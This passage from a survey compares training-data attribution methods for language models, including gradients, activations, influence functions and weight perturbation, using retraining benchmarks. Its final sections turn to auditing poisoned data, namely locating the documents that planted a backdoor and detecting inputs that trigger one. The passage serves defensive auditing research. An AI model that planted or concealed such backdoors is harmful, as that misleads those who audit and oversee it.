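In the last two methods, α comes from the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output on the training example, so it serves as the error. RepSim also has this form if every example has the same importance. Loss covariance does too, as long as each input includes its correct answer, because any covariance is a valid kernel. The theorem doesn't help an auditor choose between kernels, though, and two methods of the same form can rank documents very differently.

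*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) connects influence functions with retraining. It studies linear surrogates, which are simple formulas that predict a model's loss from the tasks it was trained on. To fit one, a researcher trains many models on random subsets of the tasks, records each model's loss on a query, and runs a linear regression. The coefficient for a task estimates how much including it changes the loss. The same method works for single training examples.

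Zhang and colleagues prove that these coefficients are close to the influence scores if the tasks hardly interact and there are enough training runs. They checked this on a simple classification problem where the effects are nearly additive. The surrogate's coefficients correlated with the results of leave-one-out retraining at 0.98, and influence functions did so at 0.97. The two estimates correlated with each other at 0.96.

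The two methods can give different results when training examples interact. Suppose a query's loss is 0 if the training data contains at least one of two duplicates, and 1 if it contains neither. Starting from the full data, giving one copy slightly less weight doesn't change the loss, so each copy has an influence of zero. The surrogate is instead fitted to random subsets. If each subset includes each copy with a probability of 50%, the average loss is 0 with the first copy and 0.5 without it, because the second is also missing half the time. The surrogate therefore gives each copy a coefficient of −0.5, and the two add up to −1, the true effect of having both copies rather than neither.

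Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts this difference. The predicted difference also depends on the size of the subsets. If each subset includes each copy with a probability of 90%, the coefficients shrink to −0.1. Agreement between influence functions and a surrogate is therefore reassuring only when the data contains little duplication, but poisoned documents often come in batches of near-copies.

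### Activations and loss covariance

All three measures are directly related when the perturbation adds independent noise with variance s² to each entry of the final layer only. The covariance of any given token's score between two predictions is then exactly s²(h·h′), which is their activation similarity times a constant. The covariance of their losses is s²(e·e′)(h·h′) to first order, which is their last-layer gradient dot product times the same constant.

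The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) describes a similar result for networks with random weights. The covariance of the outputs for two inputs, taken over the random weights, is the average dot product of their last hidden activations divided by the number of hidden units. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) relates activation correlations to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), also using averages over all possible weights. A trained model has one set of weights, so these averages do not determine how its losses vary near those weights.

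Another partial link holds in a single linear layer of a trained model. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) uses the fact that a change in the layer's input has the same effect on its output as a suitable change in its weights. For example, if the weights are (2, 1), two documents with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) have outputs of 2 and 3. Changing the weights to (3, 1) raises the first document's output to 3, which matches the second's original output. In general, the smallest weight change that produces such a match has a length equal to the difference between the outputs divided by the length of the first input. When two documents have similar activations, a small weight change is therefore enough to give one the other's output at that layer, but their losses don't necessarily rise and fall together.

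Neither kind of similarity guarantees the other. The two answers to 12 × 12 have identical activations, but noise in the final layer moves their losses in opposite directions. Losses can also be correlated when activations are dissimilar, as in a small network with three weights, a, b and c, all equal to 1. One document has hidden activations (c, 0) and an output of a × c, and the other has hidden activations (0, c) and an output of b × c. The activation cosine is 0, but both outputs depend on c, so their gradients with respect to (a, b, c) are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. If both losses rise with the output at the same rate, small independent noise in all three weights gives a loss correlation of about 0.5.

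A theorem linking activation similarity to loss covariance would therefore need further conditions, at least on the errors and on how much the documents share in earlier layers. Adam and colleagues call the relationship "a key open question", and no general theorem appears to have settled it since.

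## Do the measures put the same documents together?

Two measures can group documents in the same way and still rank them differently for a particular query, so an auditor comparing them has to decide first what counts as agreement. Published comparisons mostly test agreement on the overall arrangement of the documents, the full ranking for each query, or the choice between two documents at a time.

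### Geometry, rankings and pairs

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement. It is the cosine between two similarity kernels, with each table treated as one long list of numbers:

1. For each measure, subtract the average document vector from every document's vector.
2. For each measure, fill a table with the dot products of all pairs of documents.
3. Multiply each cell of one table by the matching cell of the other, and add up the results.
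4. Divide by the size of each table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared cells.

CKA(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Adam and colleagues used it to check that the loss kernel was stable when localisation was strong.

Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same documents for one query. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The pairwise test gives the share of document pairs in which two measures rank the same document higher. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is twice that share minus one, so measures that agree on 75% of pairs have a τ of 0.5.

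Suppose five training documents have the gradients below, and the loss has twice as much curvature along the second weight as along the first. Correcting for curvature then halves the second entry of each gradient. Query X has the gradient (2, 3) and query Y has (3, 2).

| Document | Gradient | X, plain | X, corrected | Y, plain | Y, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1) | 13 | 11.5 | 17 | 16 |
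| B | (4, 2) | 14 | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| C | (3, 3) | 15 | 10.5 | 15 | 12 |
| D | (2, 4) | 16 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| E | (1, 5) | 17 | 9.5 | 13 | 8 |

The two methods agree perfectly by CKA. After the averages are subtracted, both methods place the five documents evenly along a line, and every cell of the corrected table is 0.625 times the matching cell of the plain one. The methods also rank the documents identically for query Y, but in opposite orders for query X, where they disagree on all ten pairs of documents. The average Spearman correlation over the two queries is therefore zero.

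Two sets of gradients can also give the same ranking for a query when the CKA between them is low. If the second entries of the five gradients were changed to 1, 9, 1, 9 and 1, the documents would still rank from A to E for a query with the gradient (1, 0), but the CKA between the original and changed gradients would be only 0.13.

A high CKA can also be misleading. If every document's vector has the same length and is orthogonal to all the others, each document resembles only itself. Any two measures with this property have a CKA of 1, although neither groups any documents together. Gradients with millions of entries are often close to orthogonal, so comparing nearest neighbours is a useful second check. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) averages the share of each item's nearest neighbours that two kernels have in common. With 1,000 documents and five neighbours each, two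 unrelated measures would share about 0.5% of their neighbours.

### Twelve methods on the same documents

Schoenegger and Roth ran the broadest comparison so far, with 12 methods that draw on four sources of information:

| Source | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | raw; scaled to a length of one; adjusted as the Adam optimiser would; corrected with an approximate inverse Hessian |
| Internal states | last token in the final layer (RepSim); average over tokens in the final layer; summary of attention patterns |
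| External embeddings | two text-embedding models, each with about 8 billion weights |
| Shared words | BM25; TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight; Jaccard similarity |

Listing a document's word-matching scores against all the training documents gives a vector for that document. Two documents are then similar if they share words with the same other documents.

They fine-tuned seven base models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on each of five datasets covering general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and tracing facts to their sources. All 35 runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For each of the 35 models, they compared the 12 methods on 1,000 random documents.

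Methods mostly agreed with others from the same family. By CKA, the four gradient methods formed one clear group and the two embedding models another. The same groups appeared when the comparison was limited to each document's 25 nearest neighbours, so near-orthogonal gradients probably do not fully explain the grouping. Rankings were less consistent, with clear similarity only between the two embedding models and negligible correlation between gradients and embeddings.

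BM25 and the attention summary were an exception. Their CKA was fairly high, but their rankings had little in common. Document length may be responsible, since it affects both measures.

These patterns hardly depended on the model or the task. In a statistical model of the agreement scores, leaving out either factor reduced the explained variance by less than 1.5 percentage points. The choice of test mattered much more. Schoenegger and Roth built family trees of the methods by repeatedly merging the ones that agreed most. Trees based on CKA had a correlation of 0.70 with trees based on neighbours, but only 0.05 with trees based on Spearman correlation. A paper that reports only one of these statistics therefore doesn't show whether the methods agree on the others.

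### How many neighbours do they share?

Schoenegger and Roth took one method from each family and compared every document's five nearest neighbours in the Olmo 3 models. The table shows the largest overlap, out of five, that they found for any document.

| Pair of methods | Facts | Maths | Code | Reading | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients and RepSim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Raw gradients and embeddings | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
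| Raw gradients and BM25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RepSim and embeddings | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| RepSim and BM25 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Embeddings and BM25 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If two methods each picked five neighbours at random from 1,000 documents, about 2.5% of documents would have one neighbour in common and about 0.02% would have two. The best overlap among 1,000 documents would usually be one neighbour and occasionally two. Gradients and BM25 overlapped no more than this. Gradients and RepSim overlapped much more than chance on instructions, code and facts, but barely more on maths and reading comprehension.

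These are the best cases, so most documents must have had the same overlap or less. An auditor who looked up the five nearest neighbours of a suspicious maths solution with both gradients and RepSim would find at most two documents on both lists.

Reading the neighbours gives some idea of why the methods differ. The solution to one maths problem broke it into smaller parts. Its nearest neighbours by gradient took the same approach, while its nearest neighbours by RepSim did not. Many prompts in these datasets use a template that asks the model to write as a particular persona, and BM25 often matched the template's wording.

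### A problem with the pairwise test

Schoenegger and Roth's pairwise results look more encouraging than their rank correlations. For each test document, they drew 2,000 random pairs of training documents. They trained a small classifier on 80% of the pairs to use the difference in method A's scores to predict which document method B would rank higher, and tested it on the rest. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

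Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for pairs of methods from the same family, and not for all of those pairs. For example, accuracy between Adam-adjusted and Hessian-corrected gradients was 0.56 on general instructions and roughly 0.67 to 0.76 on the other tasks. Among pairs from different families, only those that combined word matching with embeddings exceeded 0.65.

They conclude that two methods can agree on which of two documents matters more even when their full rankings are barely correlated, so one might still substitute for the other. This is doubtful because the classifier has one input and learns one weight for each test document, so it can only keep method A's order or reverse it. Its accuracy is therefore about ½ + |τ|/2, where τ is Kendall's correlation for that test document. In the five-document example, it could reach 100% on both queries by learning a positive weight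 for Y and a negative one for X.

High accuracy with a negligible average correlation suggests that this also happens in the real data, with the rankings agreeing for some test documents and running in opposite directions for others. An auditor who used plain gradients instead would not know which case applied. For query X, the top two documents by plain gradient would be D and E, which the corrected method ranks last. To find the right direction for a query, the auditor would first have to compute some of the compute-intensive scores for that query.

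### Why the Hessian changes the rankings but not the geometry

The mismatch was most striking for the Hessian correction. Corrected and uncorrected gradients had high CKA and fairly high pairwise accuracy, but Schoenegger and Roth describe the correlation between the two gradients' rankings as negligible.

The toy example shows how this can happen. Halving the second entry moves all the documents closer together along the second weight but keeps their arrangement, which is all that CKA depends on. A query's score, however, depends on the balance between the two entries. For X, moving from A to E loses 2 points for each unit of the first entry and gains 3 for each unit of the second. The correction reduces that gain to 1.5, so the order of A and E reverses.

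The study's approximation of the inverse Hessian may also contribute. It starts from a document's gradient and subtracts a damped average of its overlaps with the training gradients. A gradient that has little in common with the others stays almost the same, which favours a high CKA. EK-FAC, which rescales many directions separately, could change the geometry more.

As printed, the influence formula also begins with a minus sign, while the plain gradient score does not. A helpful document would therefore score high on one and low on the other, even if the Hessian changed nothing. But a consistent reversal would produce a strongly negative correlation, and the correlation is negligible, so the sign alone can't explain the result.

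### What the low agreement means for a shortlist

If activation and gradient rankings are nearly unrelated, a shortlist of the top 10% of documents by activations will contain only about 10% of the documents ranked highest by gradients. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a low-compute filter from the same family as the compute-intensive method. Because the rankings may be reversed for some queries, it would be safer to compute both scores on a sample first and check the sign of their correlation for each query.

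The study's fine-tuning added trainable matrices only to the attention layers, so gradients for the MLP layers, or for all the weights of a pretrained model, might agree with activations more or less than these did. No model had more than 8 billion weights, and none of the 12 methods uses weight perturbation. The study also did not test how well each method worked in practice, so its results give no reason to trust one method over another where they disagree.

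Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. Because the measures agree so little, auditors should name their measure in advance or report the results of several.

### An earlier comparison found more agreement

*An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compared activations and gradients in BERT models trained on two text classification tasks. One task was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first.

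They found only a modest rank correlation between activation measures and gradient measures, though it was considerably higher than the one Schoenegger and Roth found later. Including the Hessian made little difference, since influence functions ranked documents much as the plain dot product of gradients did, and normalised influence functions ranked them much as the gradient cosine did.

Normalisation made a bigger difference. One test used each training sentence as a query and checked whether the method ranked that sentence first. Another used cases where the model wrongly decided that one sentence followed from another because the two shared many words. It measured the word overlap between the two sentences in the top-ranked training example, which would be 0.40 for an example chosen at random.

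| | Activations, dot product | Activations, cosine | Gradients, dot product | Gradients, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentence retrieves itself | 0.73% | 100% | 0.01% | 95.9% |
| Word overlap in top example | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

In both tests, the two cosine measures are more similar to each other than either is to the dot product from its own family. With raw gradients, a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for almost every query. Hanawa and colleagues gave the same explanation in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), as Pezeshkpour and colleagues note.

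The two cosines agreed partly because these tests used only the last layer's gradients and both classifiers had two classes. The last-layer gradient cosine equals the activation cosine times the cosine of the errors. With two classes, the errors can point only in one direction or its opposite, so their cosine is 1 for examples with the same label and −1 for examples with different labels. Apart from the effect of bias terms, the two measures must therefore rank examples with the query's label in the same order and the other examples in opposite orders. A language model predicts over tens of thousands of tokens, so its errors are not limited to two directions, which may be one reason Schoenegger and Roth found less agreement.

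Pezeshkpour and colleagues also removed the 500 top-ranked film sentences for a query and retrained the model. The probability of the model's original prediction fell by 0.43 to 0.54 on average, whichever method had chosen the sentences, compared with 0.02 for random removal. Because methods can perform about equally well while ranking the data differently, equal performance is weak evidence that they found the same documents.

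Another test, taken from Hanawa and colleagues, compares a measure's ranking in the trained model with its ranking in an untrained one. If the two were similar, the measure would mostly reflect the text or the architecture. For activation cosines, the correlation was only 0.045 on the film sentences, so those rankings depended on training. Raw gradient dot products gave −0.29, which is harder to interpret. This test would be a useful control in any comparison, since two measures could agree only because both respond to superficial features of the text.

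### Weight perturbation and gradients

There is less evidence on weight perturbation. Kreer and colleagues show, for several photographs, the training images that the BIF and EK-FAC rank as most influential on Inception-v1. For a photograph of a terrier, both methods retrieved other terriers, including some of the same images. This is consistent with the mathematical link between the two methods, but a few examples can't establish how often they agree over the whole dataset. The two also predict the results of retraining small image classifiers about equally well, but the BERT experiments showed that methods can do this while choosing different training examples.

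Weight-perturbation measures do not always agree with one another either. Gordon and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the same tokens in Pythia-14M twice, once with the usual sampling and once with plain Gaussian noise. For each component, such as an attention head, the two sets of values had low to moderate correlations. The components also responded more alike with plain noise, where a single axis explained 87% of the variation, compared with 71% with the usual sampling. Two perturbation methods can therefore give different neighbours in the same model, so a disagreement between a perturbation measure and gradients or activations could come from the sampler.

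### Do susceptibility clusters match activation features?

Gordon and colleagues also compared their 510 susceptibility clusters with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used ones trained on activations from Pythia-70M. They took three layers, each with 32,768 features, and looked for a match in four steps:

1. Take up to 30 examples from a cluster, each with about 30 tokens of text on either side of the target token.
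2. Find the features with the highest average activation on the target tokens.
3. Count a feature as active in an example if its activation on the target is at least 0.1 and at or above the 90th percentile for that stretch of text.
4. Call it a match if the feature is active in at least 80% of the examples.

A matching feature was found for 259 clusters, or 50.8%. One cluster contained opening brackets after the name of a function, as in f(x). Its matching feature was active in 93.3% of the cluster's examples and in 4.3% of examples from other clusters. For a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to maths problems, the figures were 90% and 0.2%.

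Almost all the matched features were active in less than 5% of examples from other, randomly chosen clusters. This shows that the features were specific to their clusters, but it does not give a chance baseline for the 50.8%. A baseline would require forming groups of tokens without using susceptibilities and counting how many match a feature.

Groups drawn at random would be too weak a baseline. A feature that is active 5% of the time has practically no chance of being active in 24 out of 30 unrelated examples, even with nearly 100,000 features to search. A fairer baseline would use random groups with the same mix of tokens as the real clusters. Many clusters contain a single token, such as an opening bracket, and SAEs often have features for single tokens, so a random set of opening brackets might match a feature just as easily as a real cluster does. If half of these random groups also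 matched a feature, the result would show only that both methods can detect a shared token.

The rule also allows one feature to match several clusters. The susceptibilities place brackets after function names and brackets before multiple-choice options in different clusters, but a feature for all opening brackets could match both. The two methods would then group the brackets differently, but the comparison would still count two matches.

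The unmatched clusters are just as ambiguous. Pythia-70M may represent a pattern differently from Pythia-14M, or the pattern may depend on text more than 30 tokens back. The pattern may also be spread over several features, since an SAE describes a token with a combination of features while the clustering puts each token in at most one group. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the match rate.

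### The missing three-way comparison

No study appears to have compared weight perturbation, gradients and activations on the same model and the same documents, and combining the existing partial comparisons can't supply the missing result. If perturbation scores correlated at 0.7 with gradient scores, and gradient scores correlated at 0.7 with activation scores, the correlation between perturbation and activation scores could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. The existing evidence is weaker than in this example, because it comes from different models and mixes photographs, single tokens and whole documents.

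A direct test looks feasible on a small model. Running 1,000 documents through each of 7,500 weight samples, the number Adam and colleagues used for ImageNet, would take 7.5 million document passes, plus the sampling itself. Researchers could then compute all three kernels and compare them by neighbours, rankings and CKA. They would need to repeat the sampling with different seeds and settings, because two measures can't be expected to agree with each other more closely than each agrees with itself across runs. Choosing those settings for a language model may be the hardest part.

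## Which measure best predicts the effect of retraining?

When gradients and activations rank the same documents differently, retraining can show which ranking better reflects the documents' effect on a model. Gradient measures have generally predicted the effect of retraining better than plain activation similarity. The BIF has matched EK-FAC on images but not on text, and two methods designed specifically to predict retraining have done better than the standard gradient methods.

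### The linear datamodeling score

Most of these comparisons use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). Computing it takes five steps:

1. Choose a query, and use the method under test to score every training document for it.
2. Draw random subsets of the training data, each containing half of it, for example.
3. Add up the scores of the documents in each subset. The total is the method's prediction for that subset.
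4. Train a new model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the results, then average it over many queries.

Suppose the query is the French recipe. A method predicts that training on a French menu would lower the recipe's loss by 0.5, on the English recipe by 0.3, on the legal notice by 0.1 and on a weather report by 0.

| Training subset | Predicted fall in loss | Loss after retraining |
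|---|---|---|
| English recipe and menu | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Menu and weather report | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| English recipe and notice | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Notice and weather report | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The method ranks the best and worst subsets correctly but swaps the two in the middle, which gives an LDS of 0.8. The LDS depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it.

Leave-one-out retraining is more direct, but the effect of a single document is usually smaller than the chance differences between training runs. Suppose removing a document raises the average loss on a query by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.028, which is 28 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005 would take about 3,200 pairs of runs. Removing half the data has a much larger effect,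 and Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough to estimate the LDS.

Chance still lowers the score, so Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, trained between 5 and 100 models on each of 100 subsets and averaged their losses. With one model per subset, even a perfect method would score below 1. If chance and the choice of subset contribute equally to the variation in loss, the highest possible correlation is about 0.71. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky.

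### The BIF and EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues tested four methods on ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 100 new models on random subsets, used 10,000 test images as queries, and repeated the experiment with five seeds.

The BIF and EK-FAC predicted the effect of retraining about equally well. EK-FAC scored slightly higher when the experiment covered more training images, though within the margin of error, and the BIF scored slightly higher when it covered fewer. Both consistently beat TRAK and the plain dot product of gradients. TRAK used only one trained model, and averaging over several might have improved its result. The paper plots these scores without listing exact values.

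The scores varied widely between seeds, although those for the BIF and EK-FAC rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions miss part of the effect of individual examples. Their setup may have affected the scores, because the original model trained for eight passes through the data and the retrained models for only one. They also correlate predictions with losses across queries for each subset, whereas Park and colleagues do so across subsets for each query, so the scores may partly reflect which queries are hard.

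On text, the BIF did worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences and predicted the losses on 256 other sequences. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.221, the gradient dot product 0.198 and the BIF 0.110, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The BIF's score was the best from a wide search over sampler settings, so an auditor with no retraining results to tune against could easily do worse.

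Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better samplers to close it. The sampler also changed only the attention weights, while fine-tuning changed all the weights, so the BIF may have missed effects in the other layers.

### Why the faster method depends on the task

EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on ResNet-9, but in a separate test on the largest Pythia models, the BIF was about 100 times faster. This is mainly because EK-FAC needs a large fixed amount of computation for each model, which increases with model size, while the BIF's computation increases with the number of documents.

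The BIF needs a forward pass for every document and query at every draw of the weights. With 400 draws, 47,500 training images and 10,000 queries, that comes to 23 million passes through a small network. The Pythia test used 2,000 draws but only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, or about 836,000 passes.

EK-FAC first estimates the curvature of the loss. For the Pythia models, Kreer and colleagues used a million text samples for this, regardless of how many documents they wanted to score. EK-FAC then decomposes matrices for each layer, which takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width. Doubling the width multiplies that work by eight, but the number of weights in the layer by only four.

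The factor of 100 probably overstates the BIF's advantage in practice. To fit EK-FAC into memory, Kreer and colleagues used a setting that moves some of the work to slower processors, and their timing excludes any search for good sampler settings. They also didn't retrain these models, so the test compares speed but not accuracy. In an example with Pythia-2.8B, the top-ranked sequences from both methods made little obvious sense.

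EK-FAC would probably regain its lead on a large collection, where its fixed cost is spread over many more scores.

### Activations and trained embeddings

Activation similarity scores poorly on the LDS. Park and colleagues found that it could not make meaningful predictions for an image classifier or a BERT text classifier. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction datasets.

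| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| GTE-Small, an external text embedding | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| TF-IDF word matching | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| TracIn | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LESS | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LoGra, compressed gradients corrected for curvature | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
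| AirRep | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The model's activations predicted the effect of retraining less well than counting shared words did, even though RepSim found examples of the same class almost perfectly. The two tests measure different things. The LDS adds up the scores of every document in a subset, so small errors on irrelevant documents accumulate.

Suppose that only 4 of 1,000 training documents affect a query, each by 1 unit, and that a method scores those four correctly but gives the other 996 random scores with a standard deviation of 0.2. The four documents would almost certainly top the ranking, yet the method's LDS would be only about 0.3, because the errors contribute ten times as much variance to the predicted totals as the four real effects.

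AirRep, which Sun and colleagues introduced, learns to predict retraining directly. It starts from GTE-Small, a text-embedding model with 30 million weights, and adapts it in three steps:

1. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B separately on 10,000 small training sets of 1,000 examples each, and record each new model's losses on held-out examples.
2. For each held-out example, compare pairs of training sets to see which one led to the lower loss.
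3. Train the embedding to give that set the higher score.

AirRep also replaces the sum over documents with a weighted average that gives more weight to documents with the strongest similarity to the query, positive or negative. If two documents have similarities of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Training the embedding raised the average LDS from 0.08 to 0.20, and adding the weighted average raised it further to 0.26. The trained embedding processes text about 80 times faster than LoGra.

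Sun and colleagues applied the same embedding, AirRep, to Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights, and it did about as well as the best gradient methods with much less computation. But like other external embeddings, AirRep estimates what training on a text usually does, which may differ from what a particular model learned from it.

### Results by task in DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* tests whether attribution scores are useful for particular tasks. In one task, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 ordinary chats. A harder version adds refusals of unsafe requests. The evaluation metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above all the others and less than about 0.01 for a random ranking.

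Another task is to find the training examples behind false facts. Besides counting the false answers left after removal and retraining, the benchmark measures the share of those examples in each method's top 50. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, refusals added | False facts in top 50 | False answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | not tested | not tested | 0.24 | 22% |
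| Activations (RepSim) | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 28% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 24% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 10% |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 15% |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 15% |

Activations were best at finding unsafe examples, and the gradient cosine was best on false facts. Both beat the gradient dot product at finding the relevant examples in each task, which again shows the value of normalisation. Every method got worse when the data included refusals, because refusals resemble unsafe examples in style. WildGuard, a language model trained to detect unsafe text, dropped only from 0.83 to 0.82.

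The last two columns show that finding relevant examples is different from finding the ones that matter most. Activations found almost as many of the false facts as the gradient cosine did, but removing their top picks left nearly three times as many false answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 20% and 1%. The benchmark includes only questions that the original model always answered falsely, and it has no reported control in which random examples are removed, so the differences between methods are more informative than the overall drop in false answers.

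The retraining results on unsafe data are harder to interpret. Activations ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, with an average score of 0.99 against 0.63 for LESS. Yet in all three datasets, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest left a safer model than removing the top 30 by activations. In one dataset, the model's rate of seriously unsafe answers rose from 60% to 74% after the top 30 by activations were removed. Chance differences between training runs may explain much of this, because the benchmark generated answers five times but trained each model only once.

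Gradient cosine was no better than random selection for choosing fine-tuning data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 60.6% on three tests after fine-tuning on examples chosen by gradient cosine, compared with 62.1% when activations were used to choose them and 61.8% when they were chosen at random. In pretraining, all the methods beat random selection by less than 1.1 percentage points on average. At the later of two checkpoints, the best method was a classifier that rates how educational a text is.

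### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) shows that the effect of training data can be highly predictable, despite the low LDS values above. When a random 1% of the data was removed, its method reached an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. The better of TRAK and EK-FAC reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and neither did better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

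MAGIC fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, then works backwards through every training step to calculate how each example changed the final model. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which starts at 0. It trains once on document A and then once on document B, with a step size of 0.5. The loss is ½(w − 1)² on A and ½(w − 3)² on B.

1. If A has a weight of 1 + ε in the data, the first step moves w to 0.5 × (1 + ε).
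2. The second step moves w halfway from there to 3, which gives 1.75 + 0.25ε.
3. Document A therefore contributes 0.25 to the final weight. Removing it means setting ε to −1, which correctly gives 1.5.

Training on B halved the effect of A. An influence function computed from the final weights does not account for the order in which the model was trained on A and B.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so the method suits an auditor with one important question better than one who wants a table of similarities for thousands of documents. For a single query on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one A100. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long, but their running time hardly increases with more queries. MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data is removed. It also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes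 in the data, which can require modifying the procedure.

Because Ilyas and Engstrom removed the randomness from training, their scores are not comparable with those of Kreer and colleagues. SOURCE, a method from Bae, Lin and colleagues, uses less compute. It approximates the same calculation from six checkpoints, and it predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier methods did.

### What do influence functions predict?

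Influence functions have often predicted the effects of leave-one-out retraining poorly in deep networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, cites Basu, Pope and Feizi among studies that often found almost no correlation between predicted and measured effects. The usual derivation assumes that training reaches a single minimum, which is not true of a typical language model. If this objection holds, a high influence score is weak evidence that removing a document would change the model's behaviour.

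One reply is that retraining from scratch is the wrong comparison, because influence functions estimate how the current model would adjust, which is the local question Bae, Ng and colleagues identified in 2022.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead defend the link with retraining. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and argue that influence functions predict how removing a document shifts that distribution. In one experiment, they predicted leave-one-out effects by differentiating through training. The predictions barely correlated with the actual effects for individual models, but correlated clearly when both were averaged over many seeds.

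They also prove that this kind of calculation approaches the influence function as training continues, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows the loss to have many minima but requires training to settle into one of them. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

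This explains why single leave-one-out runs look so bad, but averaging can't remove errors from a method's approximations. The gap between MAGIC and EK-FAC suggests that those errors are large, although a test with fixed seeds also favours MAGIC, because EK-FAC was not designed to predict the outcome of one particular run.

Averages can also hide an effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs. The LDS would largely fail to reflect this change, so they propose versions of the score that compare whole distributions of predictions.

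### Is retraining the right test for groups?

Sun and colleagues found that GTE-Small grouped documents better than AirRep but predicted retraining worse. On SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe answers, they checked whether each example's top-ranked training example had the same safety label. It did 90.6% of the time with GTE-Small and 87.2% with AirRep. AirRep's LDS was much higher, at 0.46 against 0.27.

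The LDS is also a poor test of what happens when a whole group is removed. If 250 documents carry a backdoor, a random half of the training data will nearly always contain between 100 and 150 of them, so none of the retrained models would show the effect of removing the whole group.

A more suitable test would remove half of a cluster, retrain with several seeds, and measure the loss on the other half. If this raises the loss more than removing the same number of random documents does, the model was learning something that the cluster's members share. Clusters from an external text embedding would often pass this test too, since documents on the same subject help a model predict one another. They should therefore be the baseline for clusters based on the audited model's own losses, gradients or activations.

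## Which measure best finds poisoned data?

An auditor may need to find the training documents that planted a backdoor, or to detect when an input to a finished model triggers one. Activation similarity has beaten influence functions, though not the best gradient methods, at finding these documents in language models. Loss correlation has beaten activation detectors at detecting triggering inputs. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other, because a method that recognises triggered prompts one at a time could still be too slow, or raise too many false alarms, to search a training set.

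### Poison as a group of its own

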